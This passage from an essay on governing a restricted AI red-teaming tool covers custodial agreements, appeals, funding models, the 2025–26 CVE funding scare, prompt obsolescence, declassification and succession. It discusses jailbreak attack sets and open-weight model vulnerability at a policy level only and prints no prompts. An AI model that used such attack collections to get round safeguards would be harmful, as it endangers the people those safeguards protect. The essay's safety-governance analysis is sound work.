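The dispute over Nextstrain's feed shows the problem with defining a permitted purpose only in old emails. ELIXIR Luxembourg's *ELIXIR-LU Data Use Agreement* (2024), a model contract for research data, ties access to a project described in an annex. A custodian could do the same and require a dated amendment whenever the project changes. The developer's agreement with the custodian also needs to list permitted purposes, or the custodian could start selling a service the developer never intended.

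**Changes to the tool.** The agreement should let the custodian make repairs, such as fixing a crash, without permission. The panel should first review any change that could make the tool more dangerous, such as training the auditor model on a new set of successful attacks. The custodian should also keep the old version until users have finished any study that depends on it.

The contract has to define what counts as onward sharing, because two careful organisations can disagree about whether a trusted research environment protects data or leaks them. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend such environments as a safeguard for dangerous data, but according to GISAID's *Individual One redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026), a university laboratory learned in 2022 that it could not store GISAID's data in one.

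Marking data can help trace a leak to its source. GISAID says it found a shared login by adding distinctive marks to a data feed and checking where people had connected from. The custodian needs auditing too. The *nCoV Data Platform Terms of Data Submission* (2020), written by the research consortium ISARIC for Covid-19 data, requires the body holding personal data to keep records that demonstrate its compliance and to report a breach to the contributor within 24 hours. A developer could ask the custodian of a dangerous tool to accept the same terms.

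A custodian could publish a short, anonymous summary of every refusal and suspension at fixed intervals, with the rule it applied, so that users could see whether it treats similar cases alike. GISAID, by contrast, published redacted letters only after the disputes had become public, and Bedford recognised himself in its description of "individual four". The custodian's summaries would have to leave out anything that revealed an unfixed weakness.

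**Appeals.** Nobody who advised on the original decision should hear the appeal. The agreement should set a deadline and specify whether the appeal ruling binds the custodian and whether the user keeps access during the appeal. GISAID's board either failed to meet most of these requirements or left them unsettled.

Whoever makes a decision should be liable for the harm it causes. If a developer can force the custodian to keep a user, the developer should pay for the harm that user does. Otherwise, the developer can take risks with the custodian's money. A developer that wants no liability therefore has a good reason to give up that power.

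The agreement should name the party that determines which export controls apply and applies for any licences. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the country. Neither the developer nor a board can override such a rule, so the contract should let the custodian refuse a user on legal grounds.

**Return or destruction.** ISARIC's terms let a contributor direct the holder in writing to delete or return personal data when the agreement ends, unless the law requires the holder to keep them. GISAID's *Individual Two redacted correspondence 20 Jan 2026* (2026) quotes a clause requiring users to delete the data and inform GISAID. For a dangerous tool, the agreement should also cover logs, test results and models trained on the tool's output, because a user who deletes only the original file may still have most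 of what it contained.

### How a developer can keep control informally

Even when a contract gives the custodian every power in the table, the developer can still get its way, most obviously through funding. A developer that renews the custodian's main grant each year can end a policy it dislikes by hinting that the next grant is uncertain. GISAID has its Compliance Board review major funding agreements, which is a partial safeguard. Publishing those agreements would be a better one.

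Staff are a less visible way for the developer to keep influence. Engineers on loan from the developer may be the only people who can run the tool, and they will expect to return to their old jobs. The custodian should choose and manage its own operators, even if the developer trains them.

A red-teaming system also needs constant updates, because companies fix the weaknesses it exploits. A developer that supplies all the new attacks can decide which companies' models get a hard test, and users would see only that some models had scored well. To prevent this, the custodian could accept attacks from several sources and publish how many came from each.

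The tool may depend on the developer's models. If the auditor in a red-teaming system runs on a model that the developer hosts, the developer can disable the system, even unintentionally, by retiring that model, raising its price or closing the custodian's account. Before the handover, the custodian should confirm that the system works with at least one model from another company, or with an open-weight model that the custodian can run itself.

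GISAID's offer to run Nextstrain's software would have created the same dependence in reverse, since Nextstrain would have needed GISAID's cooperation for every revision. Contributors can also have leverage over a custodian. The Hindu reported that François Balloux, a geneticist at University College London, suggested GISAID had suspended the researchers who wrote the report in 2023 because it had worked hard to win the trust of China's CDC. Balloux was speculating, but a custodian that hopes for further donations does have a reason to side with the donor against a user.

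### Whether private bodies have the authority to decide

Someone refused access by a custodian may accept that the procedure was fair and still object that nobody authorised the custodian to decide. An article in UN Today makes this complaint about Anthropic's choice of who could use Claude Mythos Preview, which the company made with no government mandate or international oversight. Handing the decision to a nonprofit would remove the commercial motive but not supply a mandate, and the people who would suffer from misuse have no vote in either organisation.

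Critics of GISAID argue along similar lines. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told the South China Morning Post that it is hard to trust an organisation that acts in secretive and punitive ways, and suggested that the WHO or a respected public-private partnership might govern such databases. Think Global Health's *To Finish the Pandemic Agreement, WHO Needs a Trustworthy Viral Database* concludes that governments cannot build an international system around a private body that can unilaterally cut off access.

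GISAID responds that governments and scientists helped write its terms and that contributors choose to accept them. The contributors' consent gives GISAID some authority over the data they share. A donor's consent gives a custodian of attack tools much less authority, because the people at risk from an attack did not donate the tool.

Defenders of private custody also argue that it is faster. UN Today accepts that a binding global regime for AI is not close, because states with competing interests have to agree while the technology changes within months. This is a good reason to let a custodian suspend a user immediately, but not to exempt the suspension from later review.

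Private bodies also often have more expertise. IAPS wants a government coordinator, but it also asks Congress to fund more government capacity to evaluate models, and suggests that a nongovernmental organisation could lead the work on a common language for reports. Experts can establish whether an attack works, but their technical skill gives them no special authority on how much risk the public should accept for the sake of research.

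Many users would also distrust any single government. Think Global Health favours a WHO database partly because a government can cut a national database's funding, manipulate its data or block access during a political dispute. These risks are a convincing reason not to give one state sole control of a tool that people in many countries need. A body answerable to several states would partly avoid them.

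Such a body may not exist when a developer needs one. WHO member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its system for sharing pathogens unfinished. A year later they were still deadlocked, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Developing countries wanted registered users and enforceable contracts. Richer countries resisted mandatory contracts, and some of their proposals called for anonymous access. At the end of October 2026, *Legal experts reject WHO-proposed pathogen sharing model* (Muhoozi, 2026) reported a new objection, that anonymous access would make users hard to trace. Governments are stuck on much the same questions that divide GISAID and its critics.

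The lack of a suitable public body justifies private custody only for now. A developer could require in the agreement that custody be reviewed whenever such a body is created, and that the body then set the rules for access while the custodian continues to judge individual applications.

### A dispute to test the four settlements

Suppose the custodian lets a university group use the laboratory's red-teaming system. The group publishes a paper arguing that the system exaggerates how dangerous some models are, and prints four attack prompts as evidence. The laboratory says the group broke its confidentiality promise and wants the group's access withdrawn. The custodian refuses because the company whose model the group tested has already fixed the weakness. Outsiders can't tell whether the laboratory is worried about the prompts or embarrassed by the paper.

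If the laboratory can overrule the custodian, the group loses access that day. This is the right result if the prompts still work on other companies' models, but otherwise it punishes a critic. If the laboratory can only take back the whole system, it must either accept the custodian's decision or end access for every other user as well.

If the custodian decides alone, the group stays, even though the custodian checked only one model and may be wrong about the others. The laboratory can then do no more than complain, sue or stop helping.

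When a board vote falls short of the required majority, the people who wrote the default have in effect decided the case. Suppose four of the board's seven members vote to remove the group and three vote to keep it. If removal takes five votes, the group stays, although most of the board wanted it gone. If the default were suspension until five members agreed to restore access, the same votes would keep the group out.

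A public authority could order every affected company to test the prompts, which neither the laboratory nor the custodian can do. But it might take months to do so, and a government that disliked the university for other reasons could use the complaint as a pretext to act against it.

A short suspension would serve both sides better than any of these outcomes. Suppose that leaving a dangerous user in place would do 50 units of harm, mostly in the first two weeks, and that suspending an innocent user for two weeks does 1 unit. If *p* is the chance that the user is dangerous, suspension is worthwhile when:

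50 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*), so *p* > 1/51, or about 2%.

A year's suspension would harm an innocent user by about 26 units, so the chance that the user is guilty would have to exceed 26/76, or about 34%, to justify it. The units are invented, but the comparison shows why weak evidence can justify a brief suspension but not a long one.

The agreement could leave decisions about users to the custodian but let the laboratory demand one two-week suspension of a group's access while a named outsider examines the complaint. Two weeks should be enough to try four prompts on the main current models. If any prompt still works, the custodian can extend the suspension and warn the company whose model is affected. If none does, the group gets its access back, and the laboratory cannot demand another suspension on the same facts.

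## Paying for custody, maintaining the tool and replacing the custodian

A custodian can settle a complaint in two weeks only if it can pay people to investigate, and it needs that money every year, even if no one complains. The evidence on costs comes from biosecurity, and the best-documented funding crisis happened in cybersecurity.

### What custody costs each year

When Carter interviewed organisations that had tried or considered managed access, the smaller ones named cloud hosting and legal fees for licences as costs. They also needed staff to set up the system and check users for as long as it ran. One small foundation that shares biological data sets found that no single licence suited everyone who contributed data. The foundation needed significant time and legal fees to work out licence terms, and still worried about its liability. The US national laboratories reported no such difficulties.

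Carter gives no dollar amounts, so the table shows an invented budget for a custodian that hosts one tool for a few dozen users.

| Cost | Invented yearly amount | Why it continues | What Carter's interviewees reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | $40,000 | Users run the tool on the custodian's machines | A burden for smaller organisations, and possibly a large one for a platform with many tools |
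| Security | $50,000 | Staff, software and attackers change | Not named among the main costs |
| User checks | $60,000 | New people apply, and approved users need monitoring | Staff time for each user |
| Legal work | $30,000 | Each new kind of user or material may need new terms | A burden for smaller organisations, which wanted templates to copy |
| Expert review | $20,000 | The danger of the material changes | No established method, so organisations arranged their own consultations |
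| Updates | $50,000 | The systems that the tool tests keep changing | A continuing expense for any platform |
| Total | $250,000 | | |

Security costs about the same for five users as for fifty, so a custodian that holds several tools can spread the expense across them. The cost of legal work is harder to spread. Organisations that took in databases or tools from several developers told Carter that it was hard to follow each developer's licence.

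Updates are the easiest item to cut. Dropping them would save a fifth of this budget, and nobody outside would notice for a year or two.

### Four sources of money

| Source | Effect on independence | Effect on survival | A term that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endowment | Strong, once the donor has given up control of the money | Good if the fund is large enough | A separate trustee holds the fund and pays whoever is custodian |
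| Annual grants | Weak, because the funder can punish an unwelcome decision | Weak, because every year brings a new decision | Grants last several years and come from several funders |
| User fees | Free of donors, but the custodian gains by admitting people | Depends on demand, which falls if the tool goes out of date | Applicants pay the same fee whether or not they succeed |
| Public funding | Free of the companies that the tool tests, but open to political pressure | Can last for decades or end with one budget | The contract requires long notice before funding stops |

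Annual grants are risky for a custodian even when each renewal is likely. If a funder renews grants 90% of the time, a custodian on annual grants has a 0.9⁹, or about 39%, chance of getting the nine renewals it needs to stay funded for ten years. With three-year grants it needs only three renewals, and the chance rises to 0.9³, or about 73%. The real gain is probably smaller, since a funder may think harder before committing to three years.

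User fees may make the custodian slow to act against a client who breaks the rules, because removing the client means losing its fee. If 25 organisations each pay $10,000 a year, they cover the whole hypothetical budget, but the custodian loses 4% of its income whenever it removes one of them. Charging for each application, whatever the outcome, removes the financial incentive to approve it, though poorer applicants would then need a waiver.

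### How large an endowment has to be

An endowment can last indefinitely if the custodian spends only its real return, which is what the fund earns above inflation. The sum needed is the yearly cost divided by that return. For the invented budget of $250,000:

At a 4% real return: $250,000 ÷ 0.04 = $6.25 million

At a 3% real return: $250,000 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $8.3 million

These figures are illustrative, and neither return is a forecast. Lowering the return by one percentage point adds a third to the gift needed. Costs that rise 1% a year faster than inflation have the same effect, so a fund earning 4% would again need about $8.3 million.

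A $6.25 million endowment that earned only 3% would still last about 47 years. A growing workload is a bigger risk. If new deposits raised the yearly cost to $350,000 from the start, the same fund would run out in about 32 years even at the full 4%. Microsoft's endowment for the IBBIS programme faces this risk, since a second study has already added to the material.

A developer that cannot raise enough to endow the full budget could endow only the work that must never stop. In the hypothetical budget, security and legal work cost $80,000 a year, which would take a $2 million endowment paying out 4% annually. Grants or fees could pay for the rest. If that funding ended, the custodian would have to turn users away, but it could still guard the files while it looked for money.

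Permanent custody may also be unnecessary. Paying $250,000 a year for fifteen years and then closing the programme requires about $2.8 million upfront at a 4% return, less than half the cost of a perpetual fund. This is a sensible choice if the tool will be obsolete by then and the agreement specifies what happens to the files when the programme closes.

### The near-lapse of the CVE programme

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme is a public catalogue that gives software flaws common identifiers, so that security products and warnings from different companies can refer to the same flaw. MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs it under a contract with the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The US government has always been the programme's only funder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads*.

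On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the CVE programme's board that the contract was due to expire the next day. The message leaked almost immediately, a board member recounts in runZero's *CVE Marches On* (2025). The contract, worth $57.8 million, included an option to continue until 16 March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*. CISA took up that option late on 15 April, Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports.

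During the scare, people involved in the programme announced a separate CVE Foundation as a fallback. Kent Landfield, one of the foundation's officers, described in Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025) how heavily defenders around the world depend on the catalogue. The foundation never had to take over, because the contract already included an option that CISA could use overnight. A foundation announced that same week would have struggled to hire staff and take over the systems in time.

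The extension only postponed the problem by eleven months. In its September 2025 plan, CISA (2025) called the programme a public good that needed the agency's continuing investment, and acknowledged that many people had asked it to consider other funding sources. In a separate statement, CISA opposed moving the programme elsewhere, arguing that private bodies would put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a fair objection to a company, but it does not apply to a foundation, which has no shareholders.

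The March 2026 deadline passed without a crisis. CVE Board minutes (2026) show that members learned in January that funding would not run out in March. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, the programme had moved from leftover money to a protected line in CISA's budget. Pete Allor, a board member and co-founder of the CVE Foundation, called this "a huge change", and the foundation began to reconsider its own role.

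The new contract is secret. According to the minutes, a board member asked again to see it, and the programme's secretariat again said it could not provide it. One person close to the programme told CSO Online it was "a mystery contract with a mystery number". The board is largely advisory, and MITRE makes the final decisions. As a hedge, the EU's cybersecurity agency has launched its own system of identifiers, and the security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply stopped.

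In June 2026, politicians were planning to write CISA's role in the cyber vulnerability programme into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could stop the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

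On 23 September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the records and said it would keep leading and sustaining the programme. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, found that experts supported the plan but were unconvinced. One complained that a growing share of new records lack a machine-readable name for the affected software. Another noted that CISA could already measure many of its proposed signs of success but does not publish them. The programme was still CISA's in November, when O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, asked how the new framework would affect businesses.

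CVE is shared infrastructure whose records anyone may read, so some of its history does not apply to a restricted tool. Its users knew at once that they stood to lose something, and they protested loudly. A custodian of secret attack prompts might have thirty users, bound by confidentiality, and be unknown to the public. Running out of money would also be more dangerous for such a custodian, because the harmful files would remain after the people guarding them left, whereas CVE's old records would have stayed online and harmed nobody.

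The lessons about funding apply better here. A custodian with a single funder can get one day's warning that its money is ending, so its agreement should require at least a year's notice. An option to extend funding, agreed in advance, is better than relying on a new funder to step in during a crisis. The panel that oversees the custodian should be able to read the funding contract so that it knows when the money ends and what the funder may demand.

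The work can also grow faster than the budget. More than 67,000 new CVE records had appeared in 2026 by mid-September. Starks reports that submissions to the US government's related vulnerability database rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that AI has added to the increase. An endowment that covered the work of 2020 would have been far too small by 2025 unless automation had handled most of the added work.

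### How a stored tool goes out of date

During the scare over CVE's funding, the agency promised at least that the existing records would stay available on the code-sharing site GitHub, but without money nobody would add new ones, according to CPO Magazine. A catalogue that is no longer updated is still accurate about old flaws, but a test that is no longer updated can mislead people.

Suppose the hypothetical laboratory hands over 200 attack prompts that all work on current AI models, and that their developers fix 40% of the remaining weaknesses each year. After three years, 200 × 0.6³ ≈ 43 of the prompts still work on the newest models, and after five years only about 16 do. A company that tests a new model with the old set at that point will find that it resists 92% of the attacks. This shows only that the model resists attacks that were new five years ago. Attacks invented since then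 might succeed half the time.

All 200 prompts still work on open-weight models that people downloaded before the handover, because no company can update those copies. If one of those models could give useful help with a weapon in the year of the handover, it can give the same help five years later. The prompts therefore stay useful to attackers much longer than to defenders, and a custodian that only stores them will eventually be guarding something dangerous that no longer helps defenders. In biosecurity, better design tools could make old material more dangerous.

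To keep a red-teaming system useful, the custodian has to run it regularly against new models, remove attacks that no longer work on any model, and add recent ones. The custodian also has to compare the judge model's scores with human judgement, since a judge trained on old answers may score new ones incorrectly. Most of this work requires skilled people. The custodian could save money by updating the system once a year, but a company that wants to test a model before release needs attacks that worked last month.

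Several signs should worry a custodian. If every new model passes the tool's tests, the custodian should check whether the models also resist a handful of attacks that outsiders found recently. A fall in applications may mean that the tool is obsolete or that the forms have become too long, so the custodian should ask former users why they left. It should also check how many of the past year's publicly reported jailbreaks the tool would have found on its own. If new staff cannot rebuild the tool from its documentation, the custodian is close to holding a tool that nobody can use.

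### Review, declassification and destruction

A fixed timetable prevents a busy custodian from putting these questions off. The intervals in the table are suggestions.

| When | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | The custodian's technical staff | Run the tool on current systems and count the attacks that still work |
| Every year | The expert panel | Reconsider the tier of each part, and check the budget and the named successor |
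| Every three years | An outsider with no stake in the custodian | Advise whether anyone still needs to hold the tool |
| Within two weeks of a theft, the loss of a main funder, or the open release of a similar tool | The expert panel | Decide whether to suspend access, change tiers or begin the succession |

If a review is overdue, the custodian should stop admitting new users until the review is done. This pressures the custodian without publishing anything dangerous or destroying something that defenders still need.

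The panel can then decide about each part of the tool separately, according to its remaining use and danger.

| Still useful to defenders? | Still dangerous? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Keep it restricted and pay for updates |
| Yes | No | Declassify it |
| No | Yes | Destroy it |
| No | No | Publish it or put it in an ordinary archive |

Declassification needs a practical test, because a criterion like "the risk has subsided" invites wishful thinking. The panel could give a skilled team one week to recreate the material from public sources. If the team succeeds, publishing the custodian's version adds little danger. If it fails, the material should normally stay in custody, unless the affected companies can show that they have fixed the weakness and that few people still use the old versions.

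The panel should also check its earlier releases, in case readers could match a newly published list of attacks to an older table of results. Material should move down one tier at a time and stay at each for several months, so that newly admitted users have time to point out dangers the panel missed. Anyone who would gain from publication, such as a researcher waiting to cite the data, should not vote on it.

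A panel with no duty to publish may keep everything secret indefinitely, since nobody blames it for caution. The custodian can reduce this bias by making the panel give a written reason each time it renews a restriction. The outsider brought in every three years should read those reasons and publish an overall opinion.

Before destroying anything, the custodian should give current users and the affected companies notice, perhaps sixty days, so they can argue that they still need it. If IBBIS erased the material from the Microsoft study, nobody could repeat that study exactly, even under supervision. The custodian should therefore keep a plain description of what it destroyed, the results that others relied on, and the file checksums, which would let an investigator recognise a stolen copy later.

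Encryption makes the backup easier to destroy. If any three of five key shares unlock it, destroying three shares leaves it unreadable, provided that nobody kept a copy of those shares or of the whole key. The working copy, the logs and any copies held by users still need to be deleted one by one.

### Replacing the custodian

A programme meant to run indefinitely will probably outlive its first custodian. If a custodian has a 3% chance of closing in any year (an invented figure), its chance of closing within thirty years is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The agreement should therefore name a successor at the start. Microsoft's public account of the IBBIS arrangement does not name one.

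The successor should agree in writing and pass the same vetting as the custodian, including the pass-or-fail tests, and it has to keep passing them. At the same 3% annual risk, a successor that nobody has checked since the handover has a 37% chance of having closed by the fifteenth year. It might also have changed its leadership, moved its servers to another country or begun working for a company whose models the tool tests. A yearly check could cover those points, the successor's accounts and a recent outside security test. The programme should pay the successor for this, because an organisation that earns nothing from its promise may neglect its preparations.

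Naming a second successor helps if the first withdraws, but neither successor should depend on the custodian's main funder. Otherwise, that funder's decision could close all three organizations.

The early triggers suggested for the first handover, such as reserves falling below a set number of months' costs, should also trigger the replacement of the custodian. If the custodian waits until it can no longer pay its staff, nobody will be left to train the replacement. The money for the move should be kept in a separate reserve.

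**User agreements** do not necessarily transfer to a new custodian with the tool. Each user has signed a contract with the old custodian, and if that body dissolves, it may be unclear who can enforce the user's promise of secrecy. The original agreement should let the custodian transfer the contract to the named successor, with the user's consent given at signing. Users should also make the promise directly to whoever owns the tool, so that someone can enforce it between custodians.

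Users' identity documents and activity logs may also be difficult to transfer, because applicants gave them to one organisation, perhaps in a country with different privacy laws from the successor's. The application form should name the successor and ask for permission to pass the records on. Even with permission, the successor should repeat the checks for the most dangerous access tiers before restoring access, since it will be answerable for those users. Meanwhile, it could let people with low-risk access continue for a few months.

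**Preventing a sale** is hardest when the custodian is insolvent. Its creditors will want anything of value, and people will pay for a collection of working attacks. It is safest if the custodian never owns the tool. A separate nonprofit can hold the rights and license them to the custodian, on terms that forbid any transfer except to the named successor. A bankruptcy lawyer should check whether a court where the custodian is based could override those terms.

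Legal ownership of the tool doesn't protect the files if a liquidator sells the custodian's server with them still on it. The custodian should keep the tool encrypted whenever nobody is using it, and other parties should hold enough of the key that a buyer of the server couldn't read the files. If the custodian also owns the endowment, its creditors may be able to claim it, leaving the successor with the files but without the money to guard them. A separate trustee should therefore hold the endowment and pay its income to whichever body is currently the custodian.

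If every named successor refuses, the owner should end all access and keep only the encrypted backup while it looks for another custodian. It should set a limit on that search, say a year, and pay for the storage in advance. If it finds nobody suitable by then, it should publish what is harmless, report unfixed weaknesses to the companies that can fix them, and destroy the rest.
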